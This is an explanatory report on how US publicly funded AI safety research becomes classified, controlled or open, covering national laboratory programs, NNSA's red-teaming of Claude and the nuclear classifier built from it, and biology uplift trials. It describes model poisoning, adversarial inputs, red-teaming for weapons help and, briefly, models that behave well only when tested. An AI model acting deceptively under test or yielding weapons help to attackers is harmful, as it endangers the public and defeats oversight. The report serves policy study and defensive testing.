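# Classified, Security-Restricted and Publication-Mandated AI Safety Research under Public Funding

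## How publicly funded research comes to be secret, restricted or open

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Companies and charitable foundations pay for much of this work, and governments pay for some. Government funding comes with rules, mostly absent from private funding, about who may take part, what researchers must keep secret and what they must publish.

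Governments can fund some AI safety tests that foundations can't. A foundation can pay a university to write a biology benchmark, a fixed set of questions that measures how much an AI model knows about, for example, growing viruses in a laboratory. But it can't pay for a test of whether a model reveals real nuclear weapons secrets, because the testers would need the secrets to check the answers. In the United States, those secrets are Restricted Data, a legal category of nuclear weapons information that is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, and only the government can authorize people to see it.

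Both projects involve an information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk of harm from the spread of true information. A list of virology questions with correct answers is useful for testing a model, and possibly also for growing a virus. The term has no legal force. Treatment under US law depends mostly on who owns the information, who paid for it and whether an official has marked it, none of which reliably indicates how dangerous it is.

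### Four conditions

A publicly funded US project can be classified, meaning that the government has formally marked its information as secret and only cleared people with a need to know may see it. It can also be unclassified but controlled. In some projects, the results are open to anyone but the funder limits who takes part. A funder can also require researchers to publish.

| Condition | Who decides | Who may take part | What researchers may publish |
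|---|---|---|---|
| Classified | An official with written authority to classify; for nuclear weapons data, the Atomic Energy Act itself | People with a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know | Only the unclassified parts |
| Unclassified but controlled | The agency, where a law, regulation or government-wide policy allows control | People with a lawful government purpose, unless a specific rule is narrower | Whatever the agency releases |
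| Open, with limits on who takes part | The funding agency, through the terms of the award | Anyone except barred organizations and people with barred ties | All results |
| Must be published | The funding agency, under government-wide policy | No limit from this condition | Papers and their supporting data, free and without delay |

These conditions can overlap. An ordinary federal grant to a university now tends to both limit who can participate and require publication, and a mostly open project can have a classified annex.

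Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect (Code of Federal Regulations, *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, 2016). Before the CUI program existed, agencies invented their own markings, which were inconsistent. Access doesn't depend on a security clearance, but sharing the information must further a lawful government purpose.

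The CUI rules apply to a university only through the contracts and grants it signs. Under such an agreement, the university must by default meet a federal computer security standard, NIST SP 800-171, on any of its own systems that hold CUI. CUI can include the university's own findings as well as data an agency supplies. In September 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises both classification and CUI, restated agencies' duties to their contractors. An agency must tell a prime contractor which government-supplied information is CUI, how to determine whether information the contractor develops is CUI, and how to challenge the label (ISOO, 2026). An agency can lift the CUI controls on a document without approving its release to the public.

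Other limits apply to the people who take part in research. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) describes the US research security framework as focused on risks in researchers' relationships and behavior, whereas classification and export controls restrict the information itself. For example, agencies require researchers to disclose foreign ties and bar them from certain foreign talent recruitment programs.

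These limits are getting tighter, though they don't stop researchers from publishing their results. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, has barred fundamental research awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) also reports that the Pentagon called on 30 academic institutions in August to review their foreign ties. According to AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026), the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of US academic science, plans from fiscal year 2027 to bar the use of its money for research with entities that the Pentagon and other agencies have flagged as security risks, including some Chinese universities.

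Publication mandates make publicly funded research more open. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal public access policy directs agencies to require free public access to papers from federally funded research and their supporting data, with no embargo period. One reason is that taxpayers should get a return on what they paid for.

### How classification works

The current classification system rests on *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009 and which was still in force in 2026. It has three levels, based on the harm that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause. Information is Confidential if the expected harm is damage to national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. The official classifying the information must be able to identify or describe the damage. Officials who have significant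 doubt about the need to classify information aren't supposed to classify it, and those who have significant doubt about the level are supposed to choose the lower one.

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protecting. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads, and officials with written authority can make it, and four things have to be true:

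1. The person deciding holds that authority.
2. The government owns the information, controls it, or had it produced.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories.
4. The official judges that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage the national security, and can describe how.

Several of the categories could cover AI safety work: scientific and technological matters related to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems related to national security, and the development or use of weapons of mass destruction.

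Most people who handle classified information never make an original classification decision. They do derivative classification, which means restating already classified information, summarizing it or putting it in a new form, and carrying the old markings over to the new document. This requires no special authority. It matters for model testing because a score sheet that records which of a model's answers match a classified source plausibly restates that source, and would then have to carry its marking.

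To see classified information, a person needs a favorable eligibility decision (a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The order defines need to know as a determination *within the executive branch* that the person requires specific information to help perform an authorized governmental function.

Some of the order's less prominent provisions look more important for AI than they did in 2009:

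- Officials may classify a compilation of facts that are individually unclassified, if putting them together reveals something new that meets the standard. A question set that an agency commissions from the open literature could in principle qualify.
- A leak doesn't declassify anything. A fact that a model picked up from a leaked document on the public internet is still classified.
- When an agency's grantee or contractor produces something they believe requires classification, they have to protect it and send it promptly to the agency responsible for the subject, which has 30 days to decide. A university team can therefore begin with an unclassified federal grant and end with a classified result.

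The rules on handling restricted information also apply to the AI tools that government staff use. ISOO (2026) told agencies in March that their staff may not enter classified information or CUI into an AI system that is connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment not approved for such material. A government tester therefore can't type a classified question into a company's public chatbot, and someone has to put the model on an approved system first.

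The order also limits secrecy. Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. They must normally set a declassification date, which is ten years away by default and up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. Information exempt from this requirement includes key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Officials also may not classify basic scientific research information unless it is clearly related to national security.

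That last rule probably gives strong protection to a mathematical paper on how neural networks represent concepts, and much less to a study of whether a model can break into a power company's network, because that study's relation to national security is hard to deny. Despite the instruction to err on the side of openness, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published seventeen years after the order was signed, still calls for agencies to roll back over-classification that keeps experts from contributing and to speed up those experts' clearance reviews.

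### Why most federally funded research stays open

The policy that keeps university research out of this system predates the order. In the early 1980s US officials worried that the Soviet Union was building weapons with American science, and some wanted controls on papers and conferences. The Defense Department and the NSF sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. In 1982 the panel concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired significant American technology, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to the transfer.

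President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, in 1985. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, because companies and governments ordinarily restrict those results. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the mechanism is classification. An agency must decide whether to classify the research before it makes an award, and must review its awards periodically. If it doesn't classify the research, it may not restrict how researchers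 conduct or report it, except as US statutes provide.

An agency is supposed to either classify research formally, through named officials and tests, or leave the researchers alone. The directive does not allow a program manager to call the work unclassified but still ask to approve the paper before publication.

Under this definition, whether an AI safety project counts as fundamental research depends on whether such work is ordinarily published, not on how dangerous the results are. A university study of how to strip the safeguards from a model qualifies if the researchers would ordinarily publish it, while a company's harmless internal test does not qualify if the company ordinarily keeps such tests to itself.

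Directive 189 also makes an exception for statutes, the obvious example being export control law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that academics greeted the directive with relief, but the article also identified a loophole in the directive and the memorandum that accompanied it to Cabinet officers. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a newer source of friction, because an agency can base a CUI control on a regulation or a government-wide policy, whereas the directive makes an exception only for statutes. On a plain reading, an agency violates the directive if it puts CUI terms on a fundamental research grant with no statute behind them.

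In May 2010 Under Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter wrote to the military services that the department would not restrict disclosure of fundamental research results unless the research was classified. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) pointed out that his memorandum was nearly identical to one from 2008, and could find no stated reason for the new one. The repetition within two years suggests that not everyone was following the policy.

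The policy has nonetheless lasted. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed it in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, the group found that the policy's principles were still valid but that much had changed since 1985: commercial technology matters more to military power, academic work is closer to the market, and China is now the main competitor. The 2026 White House strategy also describes American research as open, and places its new restrictions on funding recipients. Biology is a partial exception, because federal policies already control some life sciences research that could endanger the public, including fundamental research.

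### What a donor's money can and cannot do

Most of these rules attach to federal money or federal information, and a philanthropic grant involves neither. If a foundation pays for a benchmark and the government isn't involved, officials can't classify the questions under Executive Order 13526, because the government doesn't own or control them and didn't have them produced. The questions also aren't controlled unclassified information (CUI), because the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations excludes information that a private body keeps on its own systems and that neither came from an agency nor was made for one. The team usually faces no clearance process, federal disclosure forms or federal mandate to publish, although the foundation may set its own conditions. The team can hire anyone it likes, within immigration and export law.

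Export controls and secrecy law apply regardless of who funds the research. Export controls can cover a conversation with a foreign colleague in the same building, and the Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapons information even when the research is privately funded.

A donor can't buy access to classified information. Access requires a need to know, which the executive branch determines in relation to a governmental function, so a private project can't create one, however valuable it is. Agencies are supposed to establish that need before they start the clearance paperwork. A donor can pay for related unclassified work, such as better methods of questioning a model or a practice test built from public sources, and hope that a government laboratory adopts it. The real test, which uses classified information, requires an agency that wants it done.

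Federal conditions can also affect privately funded research. Under the NSF plan that AIP reported, the leading researchers on an NSF award could not hold appointments with restricted entities or receive research support from them. Because the condition applies to the researcher, a professor with one NSF grant and three private ones would have to check the source of each private grant.

Private funding gives researchers freedom, but it can also leave them without a government decision on whether a dangerous result should be secret. Suppose a donor-funded team finds a reliable way to get a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The team cannot use the 30-day route to a classification decision, which is for an agency's employees, contractors, licensees and grantees. Unless the government comes to own or control the finding, or some other law covers it, the researchers and their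 funder decide whether to publish.

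## AI programs at the US national laboratories

The Department of Energy (DOE), which has 17 national laboratories, has much of the US government's ability to test AI on secret material. Three of the laboratories design nuclear weapons: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has sites in both states. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, oversees those three. The other 14 mostly do civilian science and energy research, though some, such as Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Pacific Northwest in Washington State, also work on national security.

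Contractors run 16 of the 17 national laboratories, and federal employees run the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The contractor-run laboratories are legally federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). The government owns each site and pays the contractor to hire the scientists and manage the research. Triad National Security runs Los Alamos, for example, and UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge. According to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, about 59,000 contractor employees work at NNSA's eight sites, which are the three weapons laboratories, four production sites and the Nevada National Security Site. So most people in American nuclear weapons science aren't civil servants, but they work on government property and can get clearance to see Restricted Data.

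### How money reaches the laboratories

Congress appropriates most of the laboratories' money to DOE for particular programs. A laboratory can also spend a small, capped share of its budget on projects its staff propose, known as laboratory-directed research and development. This is probably the easiest way to fund a speculative idea about AI safety, because no program office in Washington has to request the work first.

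Other agencies can hire a DOE laboratory too. The Air Force, for example, can pay one to test whether an attacker could fool its image-recognition software.

Companies usually work with the laboratories through a cooperative research and development agreement, under which the laboratory and the company share staff, equipment and results. The laboratory may accept money from the company but may not pay the company. Federal law lets a laboratory withhold commercially valuable results of these agreements from the public for up to five years, so a safety finding about a company's model could stay private for commercial reasons even if nobody classified it.

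### The Genesis Mission

The laboratories' biggest AI program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. Its stated goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), directs the Secretary of Energy to combine the laboratories' supercomputers, cloud computing, federal scientific datasets and robotic laboratories into a single platform. Scientists would train AI models on the data, and AI agents would then test hypotheses and automate parts of the research.

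The order gave DOE 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges for the platform to work on, and 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one of them. DOE published a list of 26 challenges in February (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*).

The order provided no funding, as Zhang (2025) pointed out at the time in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*. Some of the early funding came from the large budget act Congress had passed that July, which gave DOE $150 million for "self-improving" AI models, mainly to clean and prepare the scientific data they need. The term will worry some AI safety researchers, who use it for an AI that builds better versions of itself, but the act seems to mean something less alarming. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think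 tank CSIS, describes a loop in which laboratories make discoveries, train models on them, and use the models to help design the next experiments.

Later funding amounts come from AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

| Date | Sum | Who provides it | Purpose | Source |
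|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $150 million | Congress, to DOE | AI models for science and engineering | Zhang |
| July 2025 | $115 million | Congress, to NNSA | Speeding up NNSA's missions with AI | Zhang |
| December 2025 | $320 million | DOE | AI for science, largely at the national laboratories | Zhang |
| July 2026 | Over $250 million | DOE | The first 278 Genesis projects | AIP |
| July 2026 | Over $800 million | Members of the Genesis consortium | Contributions to Genesis, possibly including goods and services | AIP |
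| July 2026 | Over $200 million for fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion for fiscal 2027 | The Pentagon | Planned commitments to Genesis | AIP |
| October 2026 | $159 million | DOE | 12 larger Genesis projects | Department of Energy |

Adding these amounts together would be a mistake. The budget act paid for some of the December awards, and some of those awards belonged to programs that DOE had opened in 2024, before Genesis existed. Google's contribution is $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits rather than cash. The Pentagon's 2027 money was only planned, and Congress hadn't yet passed that year's spending bills. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, calls Genesis a $5 billion program, a figure well above the July commitments in the table.

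Genesis is large, and nearly all of it seems to be about using AI rather than making it safe. At least nine of the 12 projects that DOE chose in October apply AI to another field, such as fusion, geothermal energy or enzyme design. The executive order covers security and classification at length but doesn't contain the word "safety". In December 2025 Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads Genesis, told the House Science Committee how he would judge its success. The measures that Zhang reported were computing capacity, the size and quality of the datasets, how well the models solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. None of these covers whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

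By late 2026, Genesis spanned 20 federal agencies and had chosen 297 projects in its first year, with Los Alamos and Sandia leading 13 of them. Its future wasn't secure, because it rested on an executive order that a later president could revoke. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said that Genesis will last only if Congress appropriates more money for research and passes a bipartisan law establishing it.

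Funding for Genesis is also contentious within science. At the December hearing, Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat, welcomed the program but complained that the administration had proposed a 7% cut to DOE's Office of Science, terminated billions of dollars in grants and fired scientists. A year after the launch, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to the program (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

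### AI on classified computers

A week after the order, NNSA (2025) published a request for information called "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security". A request for information asks outsiders for ideas and doesn't commit the agency to buying anything. NNSA wanted to hear from AI developers, cloud companies, universities and think tanks by January 23, 2026, on four subjects:

- how to develop and run AI on classified systems
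- how to prepare data for training
- how to build and improve the models
- how partnerships with outsiders should work

Its goals included developing nuclear weapons faster and strengthening nonproliferation, the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

This kind of work requires computers approved for classified information. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, set up with Amazon Web Services, for information classified as Secret and Restricted Data. It was the first cloud the agency had authorized for such data across its sites, and NNSA plans to run its first Genesis work there. People at different weapons sites can now use common tools on the same secret data, which should make AI work, and in principle safety testing, easier to share.

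In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement with OpenAI to install its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor chips. The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network, where researchers from all three weapons laboratories could share it. By late August, Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The planned work included studying how plutonium ages and making sure that guardrails against biological threats are effective.

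For the nuclear security work, OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. The announcement doesn't specify how many researchers would be involved or whether they could stop a use they thought was dangerous. If they can only advise, they are a fairly weak safeguard. However, a company that sells a model for weapons work usually has no obligation to provide advisers, and staff without clearances couldn't have examined the classified uses.

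In July, NNSA (2026) announced two more supercomputers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which will run both physics simulations and AI agents. It expects to deploy them fully in 2027 and 2028.

NNSA mainly wants to use AI to speed up weapons work. The Department of Energy's *AI* describes models that replace slow physics simulations, and "digital twins", detailed computer copies of existing weapons that help engineers predict how the real ones will age. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that it developed using AI, supercomputers and 3D printing, and said this approach had greatly shortened the schedule and lowered the cost. Separately, NNSA leads the government's tests of whether frontier models pose nuclear or radiological risks.

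### Safety and security research

The clearest example of dedicated safety work is the Center for AI Security Research at Oak Ridge, which opened in September 2023 (Ballard, 2023, *ORNL launches new Center for AI Security Research*). The center studies how AI systems fail under attack. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research* gives two examples. An attacker can poison a model by adding bad data to its training set, so that it later gives corrupted answers. An attacker can also change the model's input without altering the model itself. For instance, a few pieces of black tape on a stop sign can make a car's autopilot miss it.

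The center's first areas of work were cybersecurity, biometrics (identifying people by their faces or other physical traits), analysis of maps and satellite images, and nuclear nonproliferation. Its partners include the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security. One of its aims is to give agencies some assurance that the AI tools they adopt will hold up under attack.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's main advantage over a university group is probably scale. Its *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes researchers using Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, to probe models in many ways at once. They built Photon to assess vulnerabilities at that scale and Lantern, an interactive tool, to try out attacks. They also test AI-based cyber defenses on a practice network that simulates malware, and they study the hardware, the data suppliers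 and the people who run the system as well as the model.

This work is useful but covers only part of AI safety, mostly attacks on models by outsiders. Many AI safety researchers worry more about a model that pursues harmful goals without an attacker, or one that behaves well only while someone is testing it. A center that started with biometrics and satellite images isn't an obvious place to study those problems, although its methods for probing models at scale might help.

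Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Data Science Institute has a "Safe and Responsible AI" subject area. Staff scientist Bhavya Kailkhura leads it and works on trustworthy AI methods for scientific and national security problems, according to the laboratory's *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery*.

Pacific Northwest announced its Center for AI in late 2023. Researchers there told FedScoop about their work on bias, security vulnerabilities and threats to national security (*Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wants to curb AI's worst side effects*). In 2024 the laboratory was one of ten that joined a federal task force for testing AI models. It has since advertised for a researcher in its National Security Directorate to work on AI assurance, which means collecting evidence that a system will behave as intended. But the center's current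 description, *Center for AI @PNNL*, puts scientific discovery, reliable energy and national security first, along with the laboratory's partnership with Genesis.

According to CSIS, Sandia researchers are developing AI for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command and control. Assurance matters in this setting because an unexpected software failure could be especially dangerous. CSIS lists the work as a benefit of AI but doesn't describe how Sandia checks that the tools are reliable.

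People outside the government cannot easily work out how much the laboratories spend on this work. Oak Ridge's two descriptions of its center give no budget or staff numbers, and the table above has no separate figures for safety. NNSA may well not have a total for AI safety either, given that it lacks one for its core mission. GAO found that the agency had collected initial estimates of the staff, equipment and materials its weapons science will need over 20 years, but had not fully assessed the cost and had no plans to do so.

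### Do company partnerships make the weapons laboratories easier to attack?

The CSIS analysis, which Jacob Wentz apparently wrote before the Genesis order, sets out the main security objection to these partnerships. The weapons laboratories keep their most secret systems on networks with no connection to the internet. Those networks can still be attacked, but the bigger worry is the less protected computers around them, where staff prepare data, train models and work with partners. If a laboratory and an AI company share those computers, someone who steals the company's model weights (the learned numbers that let anyone run the model) might also find clues about nuclear work.

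A spy can also steal a laboratory's data from a university or cloud provider that holds some of it. Wentz points to Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, which has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to reach sensitive data. DOE's planned American Science Cloud, which will share models and scientific data with researchers outside the laboratories, would give spies more targets.

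There is also a risk of escalation. If Chinese hackers broke into a shared system only to steal commercial secrets, US officials might mistake the break-in for reconnaissance of nuclear systems and retaliate much harder than they would over ordinary theft. Wentz thinks the prospect of a harsher response could also deter some attackers.

The laboratories say they partner with private companies because those companies build the best models. Los Alamos's director, Thom Mason, called the OpenAI partnership an important step in keeping the country's competitive advantage in AI. In return, the laboratories can offer unique data from their experiments and simulations, which is useful to AI companies because they are running short of good training data. Gil told Congress that if an adversary adopts these methods first, it will be 1,000 times better, not 10% better. The case for giving weapons scientists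 access to good models doesn't depend on that number, which is hard to take literally.

The objection seems stronger against Genesis than against Venado. On Venado, the company's model moved to the government's classified network, so the secret data could stay there. Genesis involves far more outsiders. Its first 278 projects included 342 institutions, among them 157 companies and 142 universities. Many of them may never handle anything sensitive, but each one that gets access to shared data or models is another possible point of entry.

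The executive order addresses some of this by requiring strict vetting of users and common cybersecurity standards for outside collaborators that cover classification and export controls. Wentz also wanted the most sensitive data to stay inside the laboratories, but the order leaves that decision largely to the Secretary of Energy.

Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group that monitors Livermore and criticizes the weapons program, argues that the laboratory's role in Genesis deserves close public attention because Livermore combines classified data, experimental facilities and powerful computers, and uses them to develop nuclear weapons as well as maintain them. A list of past break-ins at the weapons laboratories would help the public judge how risky the partnerships are, but officials can, with good reason, classify the vulnerabilities of national security systems.

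## Testing models for nuclear and biological weapons knowledge

NNSA leads the government's testing of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, for nuclear weapons knowledge because hardly anyone else can legally grade the answers. By contrast, most of what a tester would need to test for biological weapons knowledge is available in a university library.

### Why nuclear tests need the state

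The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because no official has to decide that it is secret. The Act makes no exception for data that a private person worked out alone. Data leaves the category only when the government removes it, as it has done for most of the data needed for civilian power plants.

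If a model correctly answers a tester's question about weapons design, the answer may be Restricted Data under the Act's wording, even if the model combined information from public physics papers and its training data contained no secret documents. An answer key from a weapons laboratory is very probably Restricted Data. The grades are also a problem, because telling a company that its model got a question right confirms that a particular statement about nuclear weapons is true. DOE's "no comment" policy forbids people with access to classified information from confirming or denying such statements when they appear in public.

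No court seems to have decided whether a machine's output can be Restricted Data. The closest precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political monthly, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance. He had read public sources, visited nuclear facilities and interviewed people who worked in the field, and he wanted to show that secrecy was stifling public debate about weapons policy. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that the article contained Restricted Data whether or not Morland had started from public material.

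Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction that March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide but found that it contained important concepts that weren't public and might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had pieced together similar information, and the government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled. *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue.

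The main judicial authority for applying the doctrine to someone working from public sources is one trial judge's preliminary order, and legal scholars have long doubted that the doctrine is compatible with the First Amendment. But an AI company would be unwise to rely on those doubts. Morland spent months combining scattered public facts, and language models do this quickly for anyone who asks. If a company wrote its own weapons test and the model did well, the company might end up with Restricted Data on ordinary office computers, so it is much safer to let NNSA run the test.

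### How NNSA tested Claude

In April 2024 NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models. The work became public that November, when Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that the agency's specialists were red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses; here, the specialists tried to get the model to help with a nuclear weapon. The pilot ran until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

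Classified information couldn't be shared with Anthropic, so the model had to be tested in a classified environment. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and NNSA's experts questioned the model in a Top Secret environment. Anthropic believed nobody had put a frontier model in such an environment before. The company didn't disclose what the experts found, but it told Axios it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests.

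Red-teaming is of limited use to a company that can't be told the results. According to a later account by Anthropic, after about a year of testing, NNSA drew up a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to have it, so the company could act on what the experts had learned without receiving the test results themselves.

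Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories. NNSA couldn't share classified material for testing, and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so they used synthetic prompts that Anthropic generated from examples NNSA supplied. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether each score matched the expected label of harmful or benign. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

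According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the test set had more than 300 prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, which Anthropic rounded to 96% in its announcement.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks. If the classifier's only errors were missed harmful prompts, those misses made up 3.8% of the whole test set and 5.2% of the harmful prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. In a set of 300, that leaves roughly 80 benign prompts. With no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the system would not flag legitimate discussions, but 80 prompts are too few to support that, and the company's experience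 with real users soon contradicted it.

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's real traffic. When the Middle East was in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. Another tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, then identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is a fair surprise test, although people paid to write alarming prompts may be easier to catch than someone posing as a student. Anthropic judged that the classifier performed well on real traffic but gave no detection or false-alarm rate for that traffic.

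### Why most flags could be false alarms

Real traffic differs from the test set mainly in its base rate, the share of conversations that are harmful. That share was about 73% in the test set but must be tiny among real users who ask about nuclear topics.

Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the share of harmful conversations that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged conversations that are harmless is then

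*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*]

Suppose that people hold a million conversations with a model about nuclear topics, and that one in 10,000 is harmful. (This number is invented, as nobody has published the real one.) There are then 100 harmful conversations, and at the tested detection rate the classifier catches about 95 of them. The number of harmless conversations it flags depends on the false-alarm rate:

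| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations flagged | Share of flags that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | About 40,000 | 95 | 99.8% |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 95 | 99% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 95 | 91% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 95 | 51% |

All four rates are consistent with a test that found no false alarms in 80 benign prompts. Anthropic would have needed about 30,000 benign prompts with no false alarms to show with the same confidence that the rate was no higher than 0.01%.

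The classifier is still useful, because reviewing 10,000 conversations to find 95 dangerous ones is far less work than reviewing a million, and a second automated check can remove many of the harmless ones. But a flag on its own is poor evidence against a user. A company that suspended every flagged account, or reported it to the authorities, would mostly punish students and people who follow the news.

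### Why biology is different

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. Scientists have published most of what they know about pathogens, and US law mainly controls who may possess the dangerous ones. The government's secrets in this area are mostly threat assessments, such as what it knows about a foreign weapons program or about gaps in its own defenses. Some researchers want to limit the most dangerous biological data to approved users, which would be a new restriction.

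Attackers also face different obstacles with biological weapons than with nuclear ones. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) at Los Alamos point out that governments can control nuclear threats by controlling fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs. But biological materials are naturally abundant, and common laboratory equipment can multiply them. One of the main barriers for a beginner is skill, much of which is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and find it hard to write down.

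Early studies mostly asked people to produce plans on paper, with and without AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes two of them. In an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone. An exercise by the think tank RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Even a large difference would not have shown whether participants could carry out the better plans.

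The Los Alamos team therefore ran a hands-on experiment with ten laboratory employees who had never done this kind of work, split at random into two groups of five. One group had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other had only the internet. The task, which took about three days, was to insert a gene into *E. coli* bacteria and get them to produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. This routine procedure is not hazardous, but it resembles steps a malicious person might need.

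On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without it had done so. Chemical analysis then confirmed proinsulin in samples from three people in the AI group and two in the other. The groups were far too small to show whether AI helped. If it made no difference, chance would still produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in favor of the AI group about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the second attempts harder to interpret.

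The researchers' observations may be more useful than the scores. In early trials with a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech, the model kept telling people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but users complained that reading its long answers slowed their work. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such experiments are too slow to repeat for every new model. They suggest running a few large ones to find out exactly where AI helps, then using the results to build cheaper automated tests.

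Los Alamos funded the study with its laboratory-directed research money, and OpenAI provided access to its models. Although the study took place inside a nuclear weapons laboratory, the researchers could publish the task, the scores and the mistakes.

### A randomized trial with 153 novices

The much larger experiment came from outside government. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, most of them undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were switched off.

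The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modeled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was one that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Participants received goals but no instructions, and an inventory that included irrelevant chemicals. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, which was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

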